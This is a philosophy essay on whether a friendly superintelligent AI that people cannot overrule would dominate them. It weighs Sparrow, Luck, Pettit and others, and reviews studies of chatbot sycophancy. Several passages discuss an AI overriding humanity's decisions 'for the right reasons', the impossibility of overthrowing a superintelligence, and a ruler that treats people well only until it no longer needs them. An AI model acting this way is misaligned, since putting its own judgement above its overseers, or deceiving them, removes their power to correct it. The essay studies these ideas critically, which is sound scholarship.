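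Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can subordinate one another. He considers it a category mistake to rank an individual below a company or a state, because such bodies have no place in the same hierarchy. He still thinks that people have a complaint against an undemocratic state, because its officials are natural persons who may rank above everyone else. These officials' power need not make them superiors if, among other things, they use it for impersonal reasons and ordinary people have equal influence over their decisions.

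### What the critics must say about version 2

In version 2, Kramer and Carter would start with the steward's refusals. The steward will not allow the radio station, so everybody is unfree to run one, including people who never thought of it. If requests succeed only when made charmingly, everyone has also lost the combination of being blunt and getting what they want. Version 2 also rules out every combination of actions that includes replacing the steward. In version 3 those combinations are available, at least to people acting together, so version 3 counts as somewhat freer even if the steward behaves identically in both. How much freer depends on how much those combinations count among all the things a person can do in a lifetime. Beyond these losses, Kramer has no complaint about the steward's unused power over the courts and the police, just as he has none about the giant's strength.

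Goodin and Jackson would need to know how likely the steward is to change. Even a small risk adds up over time. If the steward had a 1 percent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that it would do so within fifty years would be about 40 percent, and people who could not remove it would have no remedy. But voters can also become hostile to their neighbours or make serious mistakes. If the steward were more reliable than the voters who could overrule it, expected interference would be lower in version 2 than in version 3, and Goodin and Jackson would have to say that the people in version 2 were freer.

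Simpson concludes that people with sufficient internal controls do not threaten anyone's freedom. If the same holds for a machine, he must accept that a steward which reliably responded to good reasons would leave its people free. He remarks in passing that machines might one day protect people unintentionally, as a wall does, so that nobody had to depend on another's will. The steward is not that kind of machine, because it decides what to permit. His argument also gives the steward only limited support, because it shows that everyone has to rely on somebody's virtue, but not that relying on a single ruler is as safe as relying on many neighbours who would have to go wrong together.

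Kolodny's view leads to the most surprising verdict. If no official, owner or engineer directs the steward, the people of version 2 are not subordinate to anyone, however grateful they feel, because no other person has power over them through it. They also have equal influence over the steward, since none of them has any. Kolodny might hesitate to apply his view so strictly. He exempts companies and states because they are collective bodies, and a steward with a name and a voice, whose approval people seek, might fit into a human hierarchy more easily than a ministry does. He also accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right, though he considers it a less serious complaint than inferiority. But on his theory, the people of version 2 would have a much stronger objection if a few engineers became able to overrule the steward, because that control would make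 the engineers everyone else's superiors.

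## Whether a friendly superintelligent AI would be a master, and whether that would be bad

Kolodny thinks that only natural persons can make someone their inferior, but republicans don't limit domination to natural persons. Pettit, for example, counts companies and states as possible masters. If an AI system can also be a master, then a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything, could have more power over people than any human master has had, even if it treated them kindly. In 2023 Robert Sparrow argued that such an AI would make us its pets, and Morgan Luck soon replied that this might not be so bad.

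### Whether a machine can dominate

When a bank's software freezes a customer's account, the bank has the power over her and the software is only its instrument. Some republican writing on AI deals with cases like this, where organisations run existing systems. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the republican idea of liberty to present-day AI. In a dissertation at TU Delft, Maas extends the common worry about the uncontrolled power of online platforms to AI used in sectors such as healthcare. Sparrow instead worries about a case in which the AI itself is the master.

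Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues its goals, and the steward easily meets that standard. His 2026 paper also separates agents that follow existing plans from agents that can make new ones. Lifeguards, for example, have one plan for a swimmer with cramp and another for one carried out to sea by a current, while the council that hired them can work out how to handle a danger nobody foresaw. He thinks even the lifeguards would dominate the beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The steward can make new plans, as the council can, and it has discretion over a whole society instead of one beach.

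Pettit also requires a dominating agent to know about its means of interfering. This knowledge can hardly require inner experience, because Pettit thinks that states can dominate, and a state has no experiences of its own. It seems enough that the information is available to guide what the agent does, so a machine could meet the requirement even if it experiences nothing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar point about danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that an AI can pursue a complex strategy whether or not it is conscious.

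The knowledge condition oddly implies that engineers could stop a powerful AI from dominating anyone by keeping it ignorant of what it could do. On Pettit's account, people would be free of domination until the AI found out, which a very intelligent system would probably do quite soon. The steward could not be kept ignorant, because it cannot run the police without knowing what it can order them to do.

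### Sparrow and the pets

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence have worked on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to ensure that a future AI cares about human interests. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people would still be unfree even if this problem were completely solved, just as a dog given the run of the house still runs and plays only at its owner's pleasure.

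The comparison with pets differs slightly from the comparison with slaves because people have bred dogs over many generations to enjoy human company. A contented dog is therefore most like the people in version 1, whose wants the steward has shaped. Sparrow's argument concerns the owner's power and does not depend on the wants having been shaped, so it applies equally to version 2.

One might reply that a friendly AI would interfere with people only when doing so served their interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He says that power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

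A more modest AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it, acting as an executive and leaving them to legislate. Sparrow finds some merit in this suggestion, which he connects with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, because people can clearly use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he thinks power in a free society must be "hostage to reason". A government must justify its actions in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that sincerely consulted people would offer them justifications, but they would have no remedy if it stopped listening, just as Pettit's students would have had none if he could have withdrawn his promise of an independent examiner.

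Sparrow takes the claim that people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI from the literature, where he says it is an article of faith. Rendall and colleagues also accept it, and compare people who hope to control a superintelligence that is trying to thwart them to gorillas who hope to control humans. This part of Sparrow's argument would not apply to an AI that people could overthrow. It therefore applies to version 2 of the steward example but not to version 3, provided that people in version 3 really can overrule the steward. If the steward could ignore them and merely chooses to comply, they are in much the same position as the people in version 2.

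Rost (2026) agrees in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost tests the idea against six requirements, including accountability and resilience under stress, and finds structural failures on four of them. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures, but not domination under a permanent gap in ability, which calls for new political theory.

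Engineers might try to fix the AI's motives instead, so that it never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that such an AI could still harm us if it wanted to, which is enough for domination. To preserve human freedom, it would have to be *unable* to act against us, presumably because its design kept it from ever wanting to. He is unsure whether a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent, and he doubts that people could impose them on a superintelligence. He also thinks that fixed motives would be dangerous, because the machine's idea of our interests might come to differ from our own. If engineers in Nora's day had built a steward to serve forever the interests that most people then avowed, it might still be protecting Torvald's control over his wife's money.

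It also matters who controls the AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI which reliably served the people directing it would give them an unparalleled concentration of power, and that probably no human can be trusted with so much. Sparrow writes of what "we" could or could not do to an AI, but a few people might be able to control it when everyone else could not, and those few would then be the masters.

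Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all. He suspects that the friendliness of AI gets so much attention partly because technology companies and their founders fund work on it, and because a negative idea of liberty suits organisations that already have great power over their users. This might explain what researchers choose to study, but it is not evidence against negative liberty. He also allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be spectacular, so he accepts that something could outweigh the loss of freedom.

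### Luck and God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most people board planes although they might crash, because in the best case they arrive safely. Nobody would board if the best case were a hijacking from which everyone emerged alive after a few traumatic days, and nobody would need to know the odds first. If Sparrow is right, even the best outcome of building a superintelligence is bad, and the matter is settled in the same way. Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which run roughly as follows:

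1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a friendly super-AI.
4. We should therefore not want a friendly super-AI.

Premise 3 rests on the claim that a friendly AI could interfere in people's choices without their having any control over it. Luck does not dispute this. He goes through Sparrow's reasons and finds that neither benevolence nor consultation would stop the AI from dominating us. He challenges premise 1 instead, by asking what happens to the argument if "God" replaces "friendly super-AI".

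The argument then implies that we should not want God to exist. Luck uses a minimal conception of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks that such a being must also be good, because it would know the best thing to do and no irrational impulse could stop it from doing it. By Sparrow's standard, this God dominates people even if he never intervenes in the world, because he could intervene and they cannot control or remove him. Anyone who hopes that God exists, whether or not they believe he does, must therefore reject one of the premises.

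Some people would accept the conclusion about God. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, and he guessed that this "cosmic authority problem" was not rare.

Others could welcome God and still object to the AI. John Locke, whom *Digital Domination* counts among the early proponents of republican liberty, held in his *Second Treatise* that people are God's property because God made them, and that they therefore do not exist for one another's use. He thus accepted a divine master but rejected human ones. His reason for accepting God's rule cannot justify the AI's, because people would have made the AI. A person might also be glad that a wise and powerful being watched over the world, and still think that no company or government had the right to build one and place everybody under it.

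Luck also quotes a passage in *Republicanism* where Pettit wonders whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he has described. Luck suggests that Pettit's own intuitions may favour such rulers, but allows that the remark may be just a figure of speech. Either way, the passage gives Luck little support, because Pettit's republic has institutions through which people can contest what the state does. The passage suggests at most that superhuman creatures would run those institutions well, not that they could govern without them.

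### The attack on the aliens

Luck then gives his own reason for thinking that people should not want complete freedom. He describes two possible futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly super-AI and uses it to develop technologies that, despite the AI's efforts, make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a super-AI or might soon get one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against them, and it stops the attack.

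Luck thinks the future in which the AI steps in is better, although it does not better serve humanity's interests as people then see them. He therefore replaces premise 1 with the claim that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing can dominate us "for the right reasons". He calls this optimal freedom. A good dominator would leave people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere whenever interfering was right.

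Sparrow could agree about the aliens without giving up any republican principle, because otherwise humans would dominate everyone else. Republicans have never thought that freedom includes a right to attack people. They accept laws against murder, provided that the citizens subject to those laws control them. The story shows that humanity might need restraining, but a power limited to preventing wars of aggression could do that. People might also bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did, while they were still thinking clearly. Neither arrangement would let the AI decide matters such as who may open a radio station.

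The phrase "dominated for the right reasons" also conflates having a power with using it, which Pettit distinguishes. Reasons apply to particular uses. The AI may have an excellent reason to stop the alien fleet, but that reason doesn't justify its continuing power to freeze anyone's savings. Luck would have to show that only a general power over people could have prevented the attack.

The example also doesn't show that losing freedom is no loss. Luck says that if a friendly super-AI would be bad, this would not be because it left us less free, so long as the right kind of agent was responsible. But he also says that the value of interfering must be weighed against the loss of freedom. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. Interfering does enough good to outweigh the loss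 of freedom only in the case of the burning, which implies that freedom counts for something in both. On this reading, Luck and Sparrow are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think that people under a friendly super-AI would be less free, but they disagree about how much good it would have to do to make up for that.

Luck also imagines an alien civilisation so advanced that it could interfere with us at any time, and so benevolent and wise that it would do so only when that was right. He finds something suspect in wishing that no such civilisation existed. Many people will share this reaction, much as they may feel that Kramer's gentle giant does the villagers no wrong by being strong. But these aliens live far away and have no part in running our affairs, so we can be glad they exist without wanting them to govern us.

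### Parents and children

Luck gives the family as an everyday example of acceptable domination. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should be able to dominate their children. To prevent this, a society would have to make sure no parent could ever use power against a child's interests and get away with it. Gheaus thinks this would sacrifice more important things, including adequate care and the intimacy children share with their parents. But she also thinks parents should uphold the least dominating way of raising children that they can.

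Luck admits that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, so benevolent domination may be permissible for children but not for adults. He uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. In a footnote, he mentions a bolder argument, that people might be to a super-AI what children are to adults, and so too immature to govern themselves. He does not make this argument himself, but someone defending the steward might.

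The bolder argument mistakenly compares adults under a superintelligent steward to small children under a guardian. A small child needs a guardian because she cannot yet run her own life, and she would need one even if her parents were not very bright. Adults can run their own lives, and they do not lose that ability when someone cleverer arrives. A steward might make the world too complicated for adults to manage in, but it would then have created the helplessness that was supposed to justify its power.

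Parental power also ends. Locke compared it to swaddling clothes, which age and reason gradually loosen until they drop off. While it lasts, the child cannot check her parents, but relatives, teachers and courts sometimes can on her behalf. In version 2, people never grow out of the steward's care, and no one else can step in for them.

The form of Gheaus's argument does carry over to adults. If people can get some important good only by letting someone dominate them, they may have reason to accept it, but they should choose the arrangement that involves the least domination. Patients do this when they let a surgeon put them under anaesthetic for an hour. For the steward, however, this reasoning favours version 3, in which people have the same policies and satisfaction but can also overrule the steward. A defender of version 2 has to name some good that people would lose if they could overrule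 it. Luck's story about the aliens provides one, because humanity could have launched the attack if it had been able to overrule its AI. The best case for a steward that people cannot remove therefore rests mainly on the terrible things they might do to others if they had control, rather than on what is good for them.

### Who could judge the reasons

Luck's principle does not strictly require anyone to be able to judge the AI's reasons, since an AI might have the right reasons for stopping a war even if nobody else could tell. But people deciding whether to build the AI, or whether to trust it afterwards, do need some way to judge them. Suppose the steward disables the fleet and explains that the aliens were harmless, while the people sincerely believe the aliens were about to strike. A steward that had secretly sided with the aliens could have disabled the same ships and given the same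 explanation.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, replied to Luck that his approach is highly problematic if we understand how a super-AI works, and even more problematic if we do not. A large gap in intelligence makes it more likely that we would not understand it.

Rost argues that theories of legitimate authority have always assumed what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and those they rule. John Rawls required rulers to justify their power by reasons that all citizens could follow. Pettit's theory requires people to be able to tell when interference is arbitrary. Joseph Raz seems to require less. In his account, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, even if they don't understand how it reaches its decisions. A patient can reasonably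 trust a doctor without knowing any pharmacology, because she can see whether the doctor's patients get better. But Rost points out that Raz's account still requires people to be able to assess the authority's record for themselves.

The steward's people could do this for some of its work. They would know whether the trains ran and whether the hospitals cured them. They would find it much harder to assess an intervention like the one against the fleet, because nobody could see how the war it prevented would have turned out. Luck says the borderline between right and wrong interference would be far crisper to a super-AI than to us. That may be so, but the people living under its decisions would be no better at seeing the line.

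People might also agree that the steward was right but deny that it was entitled to decide. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge confers authority. For example, even a doctor who is always right about a patient's diet isn't entitled to lock the patient's fridge.

A separate question is whether anyone is likely to build the kind of agent Luck describes. Some writers suggest that a superintelligence might adopt the values we would hold if we were impartial and ideally rational, and Rendall and colleagues mention Luck in this connection. They object that this assumes intelligent creatures will converge on the same moral insights, which philosophers dispute, and that a superintelligence might recognise those insights without acting on them. They also expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves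 their own interests before humanity's. Luck himself says he is not particularly confident that a friendly super-AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

### An AI certain never to turn hostile

Suppose the steward means well, like the philosophers' kindly master, and there is no chance that it will ever turn hostile. Fears about its future behaviour are then irrelevant, and the republican has to explain what is still wrong.

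Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that the AI could eat us if it wanted to, and that this is true even of an AI that will never want to. He exempts only an AI that is incapable of wanting to, and he questions whether such a machine would be an agent.

Pettit answers in a footnote to the 2011 paper that contains the ingratiation argument. He says we cannot both treat someone as an agent and regard their will as mechanically fixed. If the woman at the two doors treats the doorkeeper as an agent, she has to think that he could decide to shut a door, so she depends on his decision. If she regards his will as fixed, he is more like a doorstop, and she no longer depends on anyone's will. By this reasoning, a master who is certain never to interfere is not really possible.

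Sparrow and Pettit both connect being an agent with having a will that could go either way. Sparrow uses the connection to question what engineers could build, but his main reply, that the AI could harm us if it wanted to, does not depend on it. Pettit uses it to make a point about the attitude we take towards someone, and that point, if correct, would eliminate the hard case entirely.

His point is persuasive about human beings. Nobody knows another person well enough to regard their will as fixed, and someone who treated a friend as a reliable mechanism would have stopped reasoning with her. A designed mind is different, because its makers might both understand the mechanism and reason with it. They could know that it would never abandon a certain goal and still discuss with it how best to pursue that goal. Pettit's own 2026 definition of an agent makes this harder for him to deny. It requires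 that a system pursue its goals reliably, but not that the goals could change. If the steward is an agent by this definition, it will still be one after engineers have made its goodwill permanent. Pettit could demand more of an agent, but he would then need to check that companies and states still qualified.

Luck gives another reason to think that an agent's will can be partly fixed. He hopes that most people are incapable of forming a desire to torture an innocent child for fun, yet they are still agents. Swinburne's God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, and few people conclude that he is not an agent. Sparrow could reply that a decent person cannot want to torture a child because she understands what is wrong with it, so reasons have fixed her will, whereas engineers would have fixed the machine's. But this contrast is less clear than it sounds, because biology and upbringing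 helped to produce her horror, and a well-designed AI might also be able to explain what is wrong with cruelty.

So an AI could probably be an agent and be certain never to turn hostile. Whether it would be a master depends on exactly what its makers fixed. A steward that cannot be hostile can still refuse people things for their own good. It could be sincerely concerned for the listeners of the woman who wants a radio station and turn her down for that reason, and its guaranteed goodwill would not let her reverse the decision. Luck himself quotes a passage where Pettit calls this sort of paternalism an exemplar of domination, because the paternalist acts on his own view of someone's interests and discounts that person's view.

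| What the steward's makers have fixed | Could it harm people out of hostility? | Could it refuse them for their own good? | Could they reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it merely happens to be kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its goodwill | No | Yes | No |
| Its goodwill, and that it gives way when people overrule it | No | Yes, until they overrule it | Yes |

Fixed goodwill therefore weakens Sparrow's objection but does not remove it. His remark about being eaten has little force here, since nobody is in danger. A republican does better to point to the refusals, which remain final however certain the steward's kindness is. Kramer and Carter would agree with the republican at least about the refusals.

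A steward that always deferred to humanity would not suit Luck, because it would have to stand aside if humanity voted to attack the aliens. Its makers could add an exception for wars of aggression, but either the steward or the people would then have to make the final decision about whether a particular attack counted as one.

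## What contentment shows about the ruler

A steward's makers might know that they had fixed its goodwill, but everyone else would have to judge it from outside. They would first notice that people are happy under it. Even an average satisfaction of 9 out of 10 is evidence that the steward is good only to the extent that people are more likely to be content under a good ruler than under a bad one. Here, a good ruler governs for its people's benefit, while a bad one uses them for some other purpose.

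### Starting from even odds

Suppose someone has no idea whether a ruler is good and puts the chance at 50 percent. Suppose also that 95 percent of good rulers have contented subjects, and that 30 percent of bad ones do. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is the same for any others. Out of 200 rulers, half of them good, 95 good ones and 30 bad ones have contented subjects. So 95 of the 125 rulers with contented subjects are good, and learning that a ruler's subjects are content raises the chance that he is good to 76 percent. When the odds start even, the general rule is:

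chance of a good ruler, given contentment = P(content if good) ÷ [P(content if good) + P(content if bad)]

The figure of 30 percent assumes that bad treatment usually makes people unhappy. A ruler who can change what people want can treat them badly and still keep them content. If bad rulers have contented subjects 95 percent of the time, as often as good rulers do, the chance that a ruler with contented subjects is good stays at 50 percent. Bad rulers might even have contented subjects more often than good ones, since a good ruler may tell people unwelcome truths and leave them with wants that it cannot satisfy. If 99 percent of bad rulers and 90 percent of good ones have contented subjects, contentment lowers the chance that the ruler is good slightly, to about 48 percent.

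| | Good rulers with contented subjects | Bad rulers with contented subjects | Chance of a good ruler if subjects are content | Chance of a good ruler if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad rulers cannot shape wants | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Bad rulers can shape wants | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad rulers please people more reliably than good ones | 90% | 99% | 48% | 91% |

The steward's people might not know which row applies to them. They report the same average in versions 1 and 2, and a woman may find it hard to tell whether her wants are her own, even when they are. If she thinks there is an even chance that a bad steward can shape wants, she should average the 30 and 95 percent figures, and her contentment then raises the chance of a good steward to only 60 percent.

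Surveying more people does not help much, because people who live under one ruler are not separate tests of that ruler. A steward that has shaped one child's wants through its schools has probably shaped those of the whole class. If each person's contentment were a separate test, two contented subjects would raise the chance from 76 to 91 percent, and a dozen would make it nearly certain.

### Williams's principle

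The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), builds a similar suspicion into his account of political authority. He takes from Hobbes the idea that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and trust. A state does this by force, so it can become as frightening as the disorder it replaced. The Spartans openly treated the Helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Most states, however, tell their subjects that it would be wrong to resist. Williams thinks a state that claims such authority owes every subject a justification beyond its power to coerce them.

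Williams argues that the subjects' acceptance of the justification does not settle the matter, because coercive power can drill people into accepting its use. His critical theory principle holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. This agrees with the second row of the table, where contentment leaves the odds unchanged. The principle discards the acceptance as evidence but does not count it against the ruler, so people who have been taught to accept their ruler may still have a good one.

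The obvious objection is that every society shapes its members. Democracies teach children in compulsory schools that democracy is good, and if all such teaching disqualified people's acceptance, no government could win acceptance that counted. Williams called the principle sound but said it was hard to decide what "produced by" should cover. He also thought the liberal idea of the autonomous person came from the same historical forces as the liberal state, so he refused to treat that idea as the state's foundation.

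Geoffrey Hawthorn, who edited the book, states the principle more narrowly. In his version, acceptance doesn't count if people accept a story *only* because of the power that others have over them. If someone first learned to value democracy at school but has since found her own reasons for it, her acceptance would count. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. A child who learns her multiplication tables in a compulsory school has no reason to doubt them when she learns why she was sent there, because the school would not have taught them if they were false, and she can check them herself. But if the same school taught her that the government is wise, and she discovers that bad governments put the same lesson in their textbooks, she has good reason to reconsider.

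This answers the objection about schools, but it may fail against a very capable ruler. The people of version 1 might read a complete account of how the steward shaped their wants and not mind, and the steward might have produced that indifference too. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects instead that the principle is an epistemic criterion and therefore conflicts with Williams's aim of drawing political standards from political life itself. That is awkward for Williams's wider theory, but it does not matter much here, because the question of what contentment is evidence for is itself epistemic.

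The likelihood test also covers cases that Williams's principle, as worded, may not. The principle concerns coercive power, and the steward in version 1 might have used only patient encouragement. But if a bad steward could have encouraged people just as successfully, their contentment is equally weak evidence of whether their steward is good or bad.

### The slaveholders' evidence

Williams thought his principle clearly applies when people at the bottom of a racial hierarchy accept the reasons for it. Defenders of American slavery relied heavily on such acceptance, or what they took for it. According to PBS's *James Henry Hammond advocates slavery*, in the decades before the Civil War they moved from excusing slavery as a necessary evil to praising it as a positive good. In *The 'Mudsill' Theory*, his Senate speech of March 1858, Hammond, a South Carolina senator and wealthy plantation owner,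 described the South's slaves as "happy, content, unaspiring" and said that one street in New York had more beggars than the whole South.

George Fitzhugh, in *Sociology for the South* (1854), explained this happiness by claiming that a master's interest kept him from stinting young or sick slaves and his affection kept him from stinting old ones, whereas free labourers had to compete for work. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), he called the slaves the happiest and "in some sense, the freest people in the world." He had gone from calling slaves well off to calling them free, the kind of renaming Berlin objected to. Even if his comparison with free labourers had been accurate, it would have been a reason to treat labourers better.

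Slaves had every reason to hide their real views from men like these. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, writes in his *Narrative* (1845) of northerners who took slaves' singing as a sign of happiness, though in his experience slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But he also recalls answering sincerely when people asked whether he had a kind master. He could not remember ever saying no, and he did not think of this as a lie, because he judged his master's kindness by the standard of the slaveholders nearby. Slaves from neighbouring plantations even fought over whose master was better.

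A slave's judgement that his master is good can be honest and still be very weak evidence about slavery, because it compares him with other masters, not with life without a master. People who rate their lives a 9 are also making a comparison, with a life they would rate a 5. If a steward has governed everyone for as long as anyone can remember, people may have no other way of life to compare with their own.

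Douglass also thought that good treatment could make a slave less content. In Baltimore he earned six to nine dollars a week as a caulker and had to hand it all over to Hugh Auld, his owner's brother. Auld sometimes gave him back six cents. This made Douglass feel worse, because he took it as an admission that the whole sum was rightfully his. Whenever his condition improved, he wanted freedom more. He concluded that to make a contented slave "it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", who cannot detect any inconsistency in slavery. His owner, Thomas Auld, made much the same point when he told Douglass to make no plans for the future if he wanted to be happy.

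If Douglass was right, a master who lets a slave think and earn will have a less contented slave than one who keeps him ignorant, as in the third row of the table. Douglass was an exceptional man describing his own case, but Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician and committed defender of slavery, noticed something similar. His paper on the supposed diseases of Black people appeared in a reputable New Orleans medical journal in May 1851 (Jim Crow Museum, *Drapetomania*, 2005). He claimed that slaves who ran away had a mental disease, which he named drapetomania. In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, he reported that slaves tended to run away both from cruel owners and from owners who treated them as equals. Douglass thought a better life gave a man time to think about his position, whereas Cartwright thought the friendly owners had failed to exact the submission that God intended.

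Cartwright advised owners to house and feed slaves well and to watch for signs that they were becoming "sulky and dissatisfied." He told them to find and remove the cause, or to whip the slave if there was none. The owner decided what counted as a cause, and slavery itself was excluded. A slave's contentment was therefore taken to confirm that slavery suited him, and discontent was blamed on a bad master or a disease. An observation can support a claim only if the opposite observation would have counted against it. Cartwright let no slave's unhappiness count against slavery, so he could not use a slave's happiness as evidence for it. A steward could make the same mistake gently, by treating any wish to overrule it as a symptom of anxiety and offering therapy.

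### Willing subjects

Mill, in *The Subjection of Women*, thought that husbands had gone further than slave-owners in winning over the people they ruled. Other masters relied on fear to make slaves obey, but men wanted their wives' feelings as well as their obedience. They hoped for a willing slave, "not a slave merely, but a favourite," and used the whole force of education to get one. Girls learned from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others. A wife also depended on her husband for every pleasure, and could usually get anything else she wanted only through him. Mill said it would therefore be a miracle if pleasing men had not become the chief aim of a girl's education.

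Mill did not dismiss people's feelings as evidence. He was willing to let custom and general opinion decide the case against him unless he could show that they had been corrupted. If societies had tried the rule of women over men, equality between them, and various mixtures, and had then chosen the rule of men because everyone was happier under it, he would have accepted their choice as some evidence for it. No society had made that comparison, so the case for men's rule rested on theory alone.

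When others claimed that women accepted the arrangement, Mill replied that many did not, and that thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. He also warned against reading too much into the silence of the rest because, in his view, people under any long-established power first complain about how their rulers use it, and only later about the power itself. When Simon de Montfort summoned representatives of the towns to Parliament in the thirteenth century, they wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and brutal officials, and had no thought of dismissing the king's ministers. So if nobody in version 2 asks for the power to overrule the steward, they may have decided against it, or they may never have thought of it.

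Mill's argument is risky because a critic could use it to explain away any woman's contentment. Mill partly avoids this by citing evidence that anyone can check without knowing women's private thoughts, such as what girls were taught, what the law allowed a husband to do, and the fact that no alternative had been tried. If he had found that girls and boys received the same education and that wives could easily leave, his case that women's contentment had been tampered with would have been much weaker.

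### What people approve of in chatbots

Approval already influences how AI systems behave. Developers often train a preference model to predict which responses people will like, then use its scores to reward a chatbot during training. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) investigated whether users like conversations that may weaken their judgement. They studied Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

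They looked for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead a user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. One of Anthropic's models rated 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 on a scale from none to severe. The most common severe kind was potential for false belief, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

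Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed actually to have adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them and then felt that "it wasn't me." The pattern makes sense if people mark down the harm they notice, since someone who has adopted a false belief thinks she has learned something.

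The user ratings have serious limits as evidence because they were optional, each covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier measured potential for harm rather than actual harm, and it made mistakes, although more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. People may like to hand over some decisions, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and they may be right to. The pattern was consistent across topics, so differences between them probably do not explain it.

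Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the sets grew, so on this test the preference model neither encouraged replies that weaken people's judgement nor protected people from them.

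In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave people either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed what they already believed about themselves and their conflicts, or one that did not. People rated the sycophantic replies 9 percent higher in quality, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. They also had more confidence in the sycophantic chatbot's ability and integrity. But it left them less willing to repair their real conflicts with other people.

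Later results suggest that people dislike bluntness more than they enjoy flattery. In the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday tasks with an ordinary chatbot, a mildly or strongly sycophantic one, or an "objective" one. The objective chatbot averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Users of the objective chatbot also had about five times the odds of losing confidence, although that estimate is imprecise. The sycophantic chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough.

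Heavy flattery can backfire. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes a study in which people rated replies, from critical to extremely flattering, to personal and workplace conflicts. Ratings generally rose as the replies became neutral or affirming, then fell once they became sycophantic, though the fall seemed somewhat smaller in some of the personal conflicts. So people do notice crude attempts to please them, but a system could still win their approval by stopping at moderate validation.

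Liking a chatbot's reply is very different from being content with one's life under a ruler. The studies still bear on the steward because people's approval was presumably sincere, yet they approved less of the system that was least inclined to please them. In the same way, a bad ruler could have more contented subjects than a good one.

### When contentment does count

Contentment is good evidence that a ruler is good when a bad ruler would have had trouble producing it. A woman who has worked for three other firms and likes her present boss best is a fairly good judge of him, because he did not form her expectations and she can compare him with other bosses. The same is true of people who grew up elsewhere, moved to the steward's society as adults, and are still pleased with it after ten years.

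Satisfaction is also better evidence about the ruler if it changes with treatment. Suppose waiting times at the steward's hospitals double, people's satisfaction with the hospitals drops from 9 to 6, and it recovers when the queues shorten. Their answers evidently depend on how the hospitals perform. If the score had stayed at 9 throughout, it would be measuring something else, such as loyalty or low expectations.

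People's contentment is, at best, evidence of how the ruler has treated them so far. A ruler that planned to abandon its people once it no longer needed them would have good reason to treat them well until then, and they would be right to say they had been treated well. To predict what it will do when its aims and theirs diverge, they need to know its motives, and their happiness is only indirect evidence of those.

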